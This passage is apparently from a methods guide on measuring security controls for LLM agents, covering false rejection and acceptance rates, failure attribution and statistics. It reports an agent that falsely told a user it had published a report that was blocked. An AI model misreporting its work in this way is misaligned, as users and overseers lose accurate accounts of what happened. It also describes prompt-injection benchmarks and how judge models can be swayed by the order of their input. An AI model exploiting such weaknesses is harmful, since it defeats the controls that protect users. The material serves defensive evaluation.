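The best reason to count the failures separately is that they need different repairs. More staging examples or looser limits might prevent the eight false rejections in the AgentGuardian test. Neither would stop the model from inventing file names, and looser limits could let more of its mistakes through. A developer who saw only the combined rate of 17.5% might weaken a control that was working correctly in six of the 14 cases. Separate counts also make it possible to compare controls that researchers tested with different models.

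But an office worker whose summary never arrives is equally inconvenienced whether the model or the control was at fault. If 14 of her 80 tasks fail, her failure rate is 17.5%, which an FRR of 10% understates and an FRR of 5% understates even further. The company deploying the agent has usually chosen both the model and the control, so it can't reasonably disclaim responsibility for the model's failures. A failure may also require both a model error and a block, as the missing control-off runs show, and assigning such a failure to only one of them is artificial.

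The people who test a control have often built it, so they also have a conflict of interest: every rejection they attribute to the model lowers the control's measured FRR. They can do this honestly, because many blocked actions are slightly odd and "the model was confused" is nearly always a plausible explanation. The 12.5-point range in the AgentGuardian results comes from relabelling ten samples.

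On balance, separating out failures caused by the model is worthwhile if the combined rate appears next to the separate ones, as it does in biometrics. Anyone who wants to move a rejection out of the FRR should have to justify it, and doubtful cases should stay in. Under that rule, the four rejections involving invented file names can be moved once someone has confirmed that the files did not exist. Moving the two involving irrelevant tools requires an explanation of why no reasonable diagnosis would have used those tools. The four long or slow samples remain false rejections.

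## Finding out why a benign task failed

A tester needs evidence that the model was at fault before excluding a rejection from the false rejection rate (FRR). The tester has to check whether the policy authorised the blocked action, and whether the agent would have finished the task if the control had allowed that action. The task's outcome alone doesn't show whether the block was correct, because the agent may find another way to finish after a wrong block, and a correct block may still prevent it from finishing.

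### From a failed run to a cause

The procedure has six steps, which go from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Log the proposed action, the control's decision, the execution and the final outcome as separate events.
2. Check whether the control blocked anything.
3. Ask a reviewer to judge the blocked action against the policy without seeing what the control decided.
4. Resubmit the same action to the control.
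5. Repeat the task several times with the control on and several times with it off.
6. Mark any failure that remains unexplained as unknown.

Many logs contain little more than the agent's messages, which can't show what happened to an action. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reconstructs security incidents from fuller records. It labels every action as attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. In one example, an agent is asked to write to a forbidden path. The record of the call proves only that the agent tried, and only a result with the same call identifier proves that the write ran. A result logged close in time to the call isn't enough, because an agent that runs several tools at once may receive the results out of order. Two of the five agent frameworks in the study supplied no call identifier, so the researchers had to add one. A tester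 should check whether the framework supplies one before the first run.

Recording "failed" separately from "blocked" prevents the common mistake of counting every failed benign task as a false rejection. If the control allows an authorised email and the mail server then rejects it, the task fails without a false rejection. Ying and colleagues call this an execution failure. They also don't credit the defence when a forbidden action fails for an unrelated reason.

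Evaluators should determine the final outcome from the environment rather than from the agent's account. In one experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a control blocked four attempts to publish a status report. Each time, the agent told the user it had published the report, although the destination server had received nothing.

If the control blocked nothing, the failure isn't a false rejection. The control may still have contributed, since some controls hide tools from the agent or alter the text it reads. The tester can detect this only by comparing the results with runs where the control is off. If the control blocked several actions, the tester should check whether each block was correct, because a correct block early in a run can lead to a wrong one later.

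For the policy judgement, the reviewer needs the user's request, the policy, the tool results that the agent had already received, and the proposed action. The tester should hide the control's verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the action was blocked may look for something wrong with it. The reviewer could still guess the verdict if every action under review had been blocked, so the tester should include some that the control allowed. Reviewing these can also reveal false acceptances. The reviewer can answer "authorised", "unauthorised" or "ask the user". If the answer is "unauthorised", someone has to find out where the wrong file name or address came from.

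### Resubmitting the action

Resubmission is a fixed-action test with a single action. It shows whether the control makes the same decision again, and it can reveal faults that aren't apparent from a result of "blocked". *Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives an example from 80 runs of a control that combined a scanner with a language model as judge. The software blocked an action if it couldn't read the judge's answer. Eighteen actions reached the judge, which returned readable verdicts on six and unreadable answers on twelve. All eighteen were blocked, twelve of them because the software couldn't read the answer.

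The researchers later resubmitted all 18. With the original limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), the same 12 failed again because the judge reached the limit before completing an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge returned 18 readable verdicts, all blocks. The 12 unreadable answers came from attack runs, so the fault caused no false rejections here, but it would have caused one on a benign action. The diagnosis would have been firmer if the researchers had saved the judge's original answers, which they could only reconstruct by replay.

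A rerun has to match the conditions of the original run, including the time of day and the earlier actions in the session if the control takes them into account. A block that doesn't recur still counts as a false rejection if the policy authorised the action.

Changing one detail of the control can also show whether the control or the model was at fault. In another small experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the control allowed only a few exact messages. It rejected both benign uploads because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the control required a line break. The project's instructions used the same notation, although it looks like a formatting error by the model. The researchers then made the control accept either form. In two new runs of each task, both benign uploads went through and the control still stopped both attacks, so the fault was in how the control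 parsed the message.

### Repeating the task with the control on and off

To find out whether the block caused the task to fail, the tester has to give the agent the same task with the control off, in an isolated copy of the environment. Resubmitting the blocked action isn't enough. If the software can restore the state from just before the block, the tester can do even better by allowing that one action and continuing the run from there, because everything before the block stays the same.

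Repeating a failed task once is rarely enough to explain the failure, because agents often succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government AI institutes from several countries. In one part, two models each made ten attempts at each of 79 security puzzles, with no security control involved. One model had both successes and failures on 45 of the puzzles, and the other on 39. If a task fails once with the control on and succeeds once with it off, the control may not have caused the failure.

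The tester also has to repeat the tasks that succeeded. Suppose 100 tasks each have an even chance of success whether or not the control is on. About 50 will fail with the control on. If the tester reruns only those 50 with the control off, about 25 will succeed, and the control will seem to have caused 25 failures that were due to chance. AgentGuardian's reruns, which covered only some of the blocked samples, had a similar selection problem.

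### Leaving a cause unknown

Some failures will remain unexplained, perhaps because a log entry is missing or the reviewers can't agree. *AgentTriage* returns "unknown" when the record lacks the evidence for a conclusion. The program applies fixed rules and a policy written before the run, so anyone with the same records can reproduce its answer. It got every required part of the diagnosis right in 86% of 120 cases that people had labelled independently. That is a good result for a strict measure, but about 17 cases had at least one error or omission. The program also can't detect an event that nobody recorded.

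Published results should include the unknown cases and give a range that covers both explanations. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* does this for runs with unreadable judge answers. With the scanner and judge but no restrictive sandbox, 4 of 8 scored attacks caused harm, and another 4 had no score, so the rate for all 12 is between 33% and 67%. Dropping the unscored runs would have given a single figure of 50%. For an FRR, the tester can calculate the rate once with every unknown failure counted as a wrong block and once with none. Reporting this range also gives vendors less reason to label awkward cases unknown.

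### Five rates from 200 runs

In this invented example, a tester runs the folder assistant on 200 benign tasks with the control on and applies the procedure to each run:

| Result with the control on | Runs |
|---|---|
| Success, nothing blocked | 144 |
| Success after a wrong block | 6 |
| Failure after a wrong block | 22 |
| Failure after a correct block of a hallucinated action | 18 |
| Failure, nothing blocked | 10 |

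The agent therefore completes 150 tasks and fails 50. With the control off, it fails 30 of the same 200 tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, each run has at most one block. The tester could publish any of five figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure: 25% | 50 of 200 | How often does the user not get her work done? |
| Any block: 23% | (6 + 22 + 18) of 200 | How often does the control interrupt a legitimate task? |
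| Any wrong block: 14% | (6 + 22) of 200 | How often does the control make a mistake on a legitimate task? |
| Wrong block that ended the task: 11% | 22 of 200 | How often does an unfinished task follow the control's mistake? |
| Added failures: 10 points | (50 − 30) of 200 | How much less reliable is the agent with the control than without it? |

The 14% is the false rejection rate (FRR) counted by task. It includes the six recoveries, because the control was wrong in those runs even though the agent worked around it. A tester who labels cases by the user's request alone would also count the 18 correct blocks and report 23%. The FRR counted by action is not among the five figures. If the agent proposed 1,400 authorised actions in the 200 runs, that rate would be 28 in 1,400, or 2%.

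A developer who wants to repair the control needs the 14%, and a company deciding whether to switch it on needs the 10 points. The user cares mostly about the 25%. A vendor who publishes only one figure can choose between 2% and 25% without misreporting any runs, so the table of results should accompany the headline rate.

The 11% and the 10 points measure different things, although they are close here. "Ended the task" in the fourth row means only that the agent failed after a wrong block. Some of those 22 tasks might have failed anyway, and the totals don't show how many. If every task that succeeded with the control on also succeeds with it off, the 30 control-off failures could consist of the 10 tasks with no block, all 18 with a hallucinated action and 2 of those with a wrong block. In that case, wrong blocks account for all 20 added failures.

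The 30 could equally consist of the 10 tasks with no block, 10 of the 18 with a hallucinated action and 10 of the 22 with a wrong block. Wrong blocks would then have caused 12 of the added failures and correct blocks the other 8, because the agent would have recovered from those 8 hallucinations without the block. In this second case, besides correcting the control's rules, the developer could have it explain each block so that the agent can try again. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to compare the results task by task instead of subtracting totals.

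A control can make mistakes without adding any failures. In another experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the agent passed a strict success check in 2 of 6 benign runs under every configuration, including the one with no control. Formatting errors had already made the other runs fail the check. Yet one configuration refused two uploads in the benign runs, and another refused five uploads and five shell commands. A tester who looked only at the success totals would have concluded that none of the controls interfered with the agent's work.

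Whether a difference such as 20 runs could arise by chance is a separate, statistical question.

### Hallucinated actions in the false acceptance rate

The 18 correct blocks no longer count toward the FRR, but are included as correct rejections in the denominator of the false acceptance rate (FAR). If the control had allowed those actions, they would have been false acceptances, even though nobody was attacking.

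Suppose a reviewer checks the actions that the control allowed in the 200 runs and finds 6 that the policy did not authorise. In one of them, the agent sent the summary to the manager as asked but also copied in a colleague at an address it had made up. The run still passed the success check, which looked for the email to the manager. Adding the 18 unauthorised actions that the control blocked gives a total of 24, so the FAR is 6/24, or 25%.

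Labels based on the user's request would count these 6 as correct acceptances. To find them, testers have to review the allowed actions in successful runs, where few would think to look. If there are too many actions to check, a random sample will give an estimate.

This FAR should appear separately from the one for attacks. An attacker chooses actions that are likely to get through, but a model's mistakes aren't chosen to get past the control. Pooling the two rates would also make the result depend on how often the model hallucinates. If the control missed 5 of 100 attacks, the pooled FAR would be 11 in 124, or 8.9%, and a more reliable model would bring it closer to 5% even if the control stayed the same.

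A hallucinated action can be authorised. If the policy lets the assistant read anything in `Q3-reports`, a request for a nonexistent file in that folder is an authorised action that will fail. Blocking it is technically a false rejection, though the block does the user little harm.

### APEX's breakdown of 813 unfinished tasks

*APEX* (2026) is unusual in reporting why its agent failed to finish some tasks. The paper's control turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads any outside content. The contract lists the permitted effects and the sources from which their details may come. One component, WRAP, rejects actions that the contract doesn't justify. Another, PLANT, puts traceable decoy values into what the agent reads and blocks any action that contains one. The breakdown of causes covers 5,486 attack cases, each of which also contained a legitimate task. The agent did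 not complete that task in 813 of them.

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Unfinished tasks | No required operation blocked | Wrong block by WRAP | Recovery failed after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 124 | 50 | 74 | 97 |
| ASB | 2,040 | 305 | 305 | 0 | 11 |
| MCPTox | 1,348 | 330 | 237 | 96 | 164 |
| MSB | 622 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| SkillInject | 180 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 37 |
| SCR-Bench | 667 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
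| **Total** | **5,486** | **813** | **597** | **218** | **322** |

In 34 of the 813 unfinished tasks, the control wrote the contract incorrectly because it misread the user's request, so these failures count against the control. These tasks can also appear in the table's other columns. For example, the one unfinished task on SCR-Bench also appears under wrong blocks. PLANT made no wrong blocks.

The columns overlap, so they don't add up to 813. Even "no required operation blocked" and "wrong block by WRAP", which look like opposites, add up to 815. On MCPTox these two columns add up to 333 for 330 unfinished tasks, so at least three tasks are in both. On MSB they add up to 14 for 15, so at least one is in neither. The MSB row also counts unfinished tasks among only 415 of its 622 cases, because the benchmark cannot score the user's task in the rest. Giving each failure one main cause, or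 publishing every combination of causes, would have produced counts that add up to the total.

WRAP blocked a required operation in 27% of the unfinished tasks. That share is low partly because of ASB, whose benign tasks are simple enough that WRAP made no wrong blocks. ASB accounts for more than half of the 597 unfinished tasks (73%) in which no required operation was blocked. Without ASB, the share with a wrong block rises to 43%. It is 60% on AgentDojo and 95% on SkillInject. A company whose agents do work like that in AgentDojo should expect the control to be involved in most failures.

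*APEX* calls the 597 cases limitations of the agent. It argues that the undefended agent would also fail most of these tasks, because the agent completes more tasks under attack with the control than without it. This doesn't follow, because totals can't show whether the same tasks failed. The undefended agent may also fail because the attack diverts it from the user's task. On MCPTox, the agent completed 41% of the users' tasks under attack without the control and 76% with it. On the benchmark's 357 clean tasks, the control reduced completion from 69% to 67%. The failures a control adds should therefore be measured on tasks with no attack.

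On ASB, WRAP blocked the attacker's action in all 2,040 cases. It then gave the task to a fresh agent without the text that had carried the attack, and recovery failed in only 11 cases. When the researchers removed this recovery step, completion of the users' tasks fell from 85% to 62%. WRAP's ability to recognise attacks hadn't changed, so most of that loss probably came from agents that could not continue after a correct block.

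### Tasks that a control makes impossible

It is much easier to tell why benign tasks failed when every failed task needs something that the control forbids. The largest experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* ran 12 benign tasks twice in each condition. Six tasks involved only local files, and six required an upload to an approved service. With no control, all 24 runs succeeded. With a sandbox that cut off the network, all 12 local runs succeeded and all 12 networked runs failed. These failures were false rejections, because the study's policy permitted the uploads and the model could complete the same tasks without the sandbox.

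The resulting 50% describes these tasks precisely but doesn't reliably predict the rate for others. In the study's smaller pilot, only one of the four benign tasks needed an upload, so the same kind of sandbox caused failures in 2 of 8 runs, or 25%. Reporting the local and networked tasks separately, as the paper does, is more useful than either percentage.

Sometimes the success check makes a task impossible for an agent that obeys the policy. Six attack tasks in the larger experiment passed only if a protected file contained the text `pipeline: v2`. The policy prohibited changes to that file, so when a control correctly prevented the change, the user's task counted as a failure.

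The agent left the old text in the file in 28 runs. Twenty of these failures came from two tasks that failed under every configuration, including the one with no control, so they can occur without a control. The other eight occurred only in configurations with the sandbox, but they are not evidence of false rejection, because the policy forbade the missing change. Before attributing any failures, a tester should write out one successful solution for each benign task and check every action in it against the policy.

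### Errors in the log that did not cause the failure

A mistake in the test can make an agent call a nonexistent file, which looks like a hallucination. In one puzzle from the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the prompt gave a file's name as `encrypt.txt` when it was actually `encrypt.py`. The agent tried to open `encrypt.txt` and received an error, and this mistake in the prompt caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another part of the exercise, the testers removed a tool but deliberately left it in the instructions, and the agents sometimes tried to call it. Searching the request and the earlier tool results for the odd value would catch both cases, because a value that appears there was not invented by the model.

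Even a real hallucination may not have caused the failure. The folder assistant may ask for a file that doesn't exist, receive an error, list the folder and finish the summary. If it then fails because the mail server is down, the invented file name is still in the log, where a reviewer looking for a model error will find it. In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, human reviewers scored hallucination separately from whether the agent passed, so a run could pass despite containing a hallucination. Testers who attribute failures to hallucination should also count hallucinations in successful runs. If they are about as common there, finding one in a failed run is only weak evidence that it caused the failure.

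The last event before a failure can be just as misleading. One of the models in the security puzzles reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. The model had mostly been repeating unproductive steps, and the limit only determined when it stopped. Similarly, a block at the end of a failed run may not have caused the failure, which is why the comparison with control-off runs is worth making.

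A failure caused by an attack can also be recorded as a model error. Ahad and colleagues examined 64 failures, all caused by an attack, and found that an existing attribution method classified every one as the model's error. This can happen in benign tests too if the agent reads live web pages or keeps a memory from earlier attack tests. The tester should start each benign run with a clean memory. Before recording a strange recipient as a hallucination, the tester should also search everything the agent has read for that address.

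## How many tests are enough, and what else moves the numbers

AgentGuardian missed 2 of 20 misleading inputs, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 10%. Another 20 inputs of the same kind could easily have produced no misses, or four. This uncertainty shrinks with more independent cases. Other effects on the rate, such as the order in which the test software lists the agent's tools, remain however many cases are run.

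### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The usual method extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate $\hat p$, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for $n$ cases. For 2 misses in 20, this gives a range from −3% to 23%, although a rate can't be negative. For 0 misses in 10, it gives 0% to 0%, although ten cases can't prove that a control never misses.

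The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the counts that Abaev and colleagues published, it gives:

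| Rate | Count | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR, both applications | 2 of 20 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| FAR, Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
| FAR, IT Support | 2 of 10 | 20% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | 8 of 80 | 10% | 5.2% to 18.5% |
| Benign execution failure rate (BEFR) | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 3.5% to 15.4% |

The test therefore can't show that AgentGuardian protects one application better than the other. A control that misses a quarter of attacks could have scored perfectly on the Knowledge Assistant.

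*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared methods for calculating intervals on simulated tests where the true rate was known. Even with 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and either takes a few lines of Python. The choice between them hardly matters here, since for 2 in 20 the Wilson interval is 2.8% to 30.1% and the Bayesian interval is 3.0% to 30.4%.

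These intervals account only for chance in which cases were tested. They leave out disagreement about what caused a failure, which could put AgentGuardian's FRR anywhere from 5% to 17.5%. Including the Wilson intervals for those two figures widens the range to between 2.0% and 27.3%. A cautious reader would give that range more weight than the published 10%.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Measuring an FRR near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 independent benign tasks, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,500.

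### When the control makes no errors

If a control's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$. So after $n$ cases without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 error-free cases to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. The upper end of a Wilson interval requires about 380 and 3,840. With a single error, the rule-of-three numbers rise to about 475 and 4,750. The tester should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false.

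*Parallax* reports 0 false rejections in 50 actions at its default settings, which by this rule is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests a control for robots in simulation, reports an FRR of 0.000 ± 0.000 over 1,000 trials. The "± 0.000" doesn't measure the uncertainty, because the standard error is always zero when every result is zero. Even if every trial had included a legitimate action, the results would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% by the rule of three.

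More trials of the same kind would not help much. The paper attributes the absence of false rejections to a clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions in the simulation, and predicts false rejections in real deployments.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running 80 tasks ten times each produces 800 results but not 800 independent cases. Suppose a rule-based control wrongly blocks 8 of 80 recorded actions. It will make the same 8 mistakes on every repetition, or 80 in 800. The first 80 results give an interval of 5.2% to 18.5% for the false rejection rate. Treating all 800 as independent narrows the interval to 8.1% to 12.3%, even though the repetitions added no information.

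Repeats do help when the agent or the control behaves randomly, but only up to a point. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the variance of an average score has two parts. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between tasks} + \frac{\text{average variance within a task}}{K}\right)$$

Extra runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to one, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance, so new tasks are usually a better use of money than many repeated runs.

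When each task is run several times, the tester first calculates a rate for each task, such as the share of its runs with a wrong block. The overall rate is the average of these rates, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The tester can also draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each, and recalculate the average. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range of averages, and the middle 95% of them is the 95% interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because different wordings of one question are not independent. With only a few dozen tasks, this interval tends to be too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

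Counting a task as failed if any of its runs fails makes the result depend on the number of runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that an attack's success rate rises through resampling alone under this rule. False rejections rise in the same way. If a control has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a task on each independent run, about 40% of tasks would count as failed after ten runs.

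Different tasks can be related too. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. PAuth missed none of the 634 attacks in its test, which by the rule of three would put its FAR below 0.5%. But attacks on the same task share generated code, and counting each of the 100 tasks as one case raises the limit to 3%.

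### A few bad checkers behind most false rejections

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of errors that occur together. Yin and colleagues asked language models to write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, meaning a program that decides whether a proposed solution completes the task correctly. They ran each verifier on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid across all tasks. These verifiers check the results of tasks and are not security controls, but they make the same two kinds of error.

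Some verifiers rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. For the nine models in this part of the analysis, these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. In one set of results for GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything and accounted for 551 of 587 false rejections. One verifier for a credit-card task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a legitimate read-only query. Adding that one tool to the list would have removed this reason for all nine rejections.

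The 587 false rejections are 37% of the valid solutions, with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points when the task is treated as the unit. Treating the solutions as independent would give about 1.2 points, but 123 verifiers accepted every valid solution to their task and 76 accepted none, so the precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of solutions.

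A control that writes a new plan or policy for each task could fail in the same way. A report on such a control should therefore include both the number of blocked actions and the number of tasks with at least one wrong block.

### Comparing runs with the control on and off

In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the folder assistant failed 50 with the control on and 30 with it off. McNemar's test can show whether chance could explain the 20 added failures. It ignores tasks with the same result both times. With $b$ as the number that failed only with the control on and $c$ as the number that failed only with it off, the test calculates

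$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the control makes no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and $\chi^2$ will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here $b - c$ must be 20. If every task that failed with the control off also failed with it on, then $b$ is 20, $c$ is 0 and $\chi^2$ is 20. If no task failed both times, $b$ is 50, $c$ is 30 and $\chi^2$ is 5. Chance is an unlikely explanation in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger in the first.

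The same percentages in a test of 40 tasks would be 10 failures against 6. Even in the case most favourable to finding a difference, only four tasks change, all in the same direction, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a less cautious version of this exact calculation called mid-*p*, which gives a probability of 6%, still above the conventional 5% threshold. This result doesn't show that the control is harmless, because a test of 40 tasks will often miss a real difference of ten points.

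McNemar's test uses one run of each task per condition, which is risky when results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that single-run benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

Controls that rely on a model also vary between runs. Jing's language-model baselines gave the same result on repeated cases only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary privilege a defence leaves open, ran several defences repeatedly on identical input. One, AC4A, scored between 0.096 and 0.136 in three runs, and a single run was enough to reverse the ranking of defences with similar scores.

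With several runs per condition, the tester can calculate each task's success rate with the control on and off, take the difference, and average the differences over tasks. This keeps the benefit of pairing, since a difficult task is difficult in both conditions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on a 164-question coding benchmark, averaging repeats in a paired comparison reduces the standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

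### Attack results that depend on the order of a list

Repeating a test doesn't reveal the effect of a choice that stays the same in every repetition. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied such choices using 400 attack cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB). In each case, the agent has two legitimate tools and one attacker tool whose description contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool and so achieves the attacker's goal.

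ASB combines the tool names in a Python set, a data structure with no fixed order. Python arranges the set using a number called the hash seed, which normally changes each time the program starts. The hash seed therefore determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first, second or last.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on servers configured to give repeatable output. With the same seed on the same server, every model produced identical results on every case. Changing only the seed changed an average of 14.2% of results for Llama 3.1 8B (17.0% at most) and between 2.3% and 9.5% on average for each of the other six models. Whenever two seeds gave a case the same tool order, its result was the same, which is good evidence that the order caused the changes.

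Most of these changes did not show up in the attack success rate (ASR), which moved by at most 5 points for any model because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. For Gemma 3 27B, two seeds gave different results on 7.0% of the cases but the same ASR of 8.2%.

Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the order predictable but introduces a bias. In ASB, the attacker tools' names start with a capital letter and the legitimate tools' names are lowercase. Python sorts capitals first, so a sorted list starts with the attacker's tool and a reverse-sorted list ends with it. Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reverse-sorted one. The difference was about 6.5 points for two other models and at most 2.5 for the remaining four. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B looked equally vulnerable with one order but were 12.6 points apart with the other.

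Order has a more worrying effect on models that act as controls. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judge models 98 proposed actions from simulated customer-service conversations. Each action came with the policy and the conversation, and the judge could allow it, block it or ask the user. Reordering this material changed six judges' decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, while the seventh judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. Repeating the material in the same order changed no judge's decision on more than 4 actions.

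For the three most consistent judges, every changed decision switched between allowing and blocking. The actions had no correct labels, so the study can't show which decisions were wrong, but a judge that both allows and blocks the same action must be wrong in one of those decisions. An attacker who can arrange the material could also look for an order that gets an action allowed.

One remedy is to ask the judge about three random orders and accept only a unanimous answer. When the researchers evaluated each action twice this way, contradictory decisions fell from 3–47% of actions to 0–2%. But the answers were not unanimous for 5–65% of actions, depending on the judge, and those actions would have to go to a person or be denied. For the three most consistent judges, the share was 5–11%, which many companies could probably manage.

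### Attributing a change to a defence

Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test of whether a defence changed the ASR. The tester runs the agent with and without the defence, at two seeds each. The margin is the share of cases whose outcome changes between seeds without the defence, plus the share whose outcome changes with it. The tester attributes the change in ASR to the defence only if the change is larger than the margin at both seeds. The reasoning is that each case counts only once in the ASR, so the seed-dependent cases could not reverse the effect even if they all moved in the same direction.

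For example, ASB's "sandwich" defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 points at one seed and 1.8 at the other. Changing the seed changed 59 of 400 results without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is the sum of these changes, 103/400, or 25.8 points. Both reductions are smaller than that, so neither counts as an effect of the defence under this test.

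The researchers applied the test to 18 combinations of model and defence. Only five effects passed. They came from two defences, one that adds a warning around the task and one that puts markers around it:

| Defence | Model | Change in ASR at each seed (points) | Margin | Stopped attacks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mistral Nemo 12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | 69% |
| Warning | Llama 3.1 8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
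| Warning | Qwen3.5 9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Markers | Qwen3.5 9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
| Markers | Qwen3 8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | ASR rose |

The test is too strict for most purposes, because it assumes that the changes could all count against the defence at once. This is sensible when somebody might have chosen a favourable seed or order. When the tester controls the order, it is better to shuffle the tools randomly for each case, repeat the test with several shuffles, and use the same shuffles with and without the defence. Using eight new shuffles and an analysis fixed in advance, Bounite and Iklassov found that the sandwich defence did lower the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B, by 4.8 points on average and in all eight pairs of runs.

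Averaging also makes small effects much easier to detect. In a simulation with an artificial 3-point effect, a test based on six shuffles per condition detected it every time, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time.

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark and from models with at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers could not isolate the seed's effect on commercial models, because simply repeating a run changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. This variation is a good reason to repeat runs on such models.

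### Failed runs and inactive agents

ASB records every attack as either successful or unsuccessful, so a run that breaks down counts as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests over a formatting problem, and ASB reported an ASR of 0% for each run. Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, inconclusive, for runs where a technical fault prevented any measurement.

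The third verdict also changes the result for Mistral Nemo 12B with markers around the task. ASB reported an ASR of 30.0%, about the same as the 30.5% without the markers, but the server had rejected 71 of the 400 cases. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs of the comparison, the ASR rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with the markers. Leaving out inconclusive cases can also bias the ASR if they differ from the rest, so their number should appear next to it.

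An agent that receives the task but makes no tool call is a different matter. The test did measure the agent, and the attack did fail, so the run is conclusive. It may still say little about security. In the decreases that the strict test attributed to a defence, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended without any tool call. Multiplying two rates shows how much of a fall comes from inactivity:

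$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{agent calls any tool}) \times P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{agent calls any tool})$$

| Model and defence | Runs with a tool call | ASR in those runs | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B, none | 94.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, warning | 40.8% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, none | 80.8% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, markers | 44.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

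The warning made Mistral Nemo much less active, but attacks also succeeded less often when it did act. With Qwen3.5, the markers lowered the ASR only because the agent did less. They also reduced the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 33.5% to 14.8%.

The reverse happened with Qwen3 8B. Its attack success rate (ASR) without a defence was below 10%, partly because it called no tool in half of its runs. With the markers, it called a tool in 82.5% of runs, and its ASR rose by 18 percentage points.

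None of these defences blocks an action, so the figures are not false acceptance rates. But inactivity can distort a live test of a control in the same way. If the folder assistant gives up before making any call, the run looks like successful protection in an attack test and can look like a false rejection in a benign one. Model failure can therefore lower the measured attack success rate and raise the apparent FRR.

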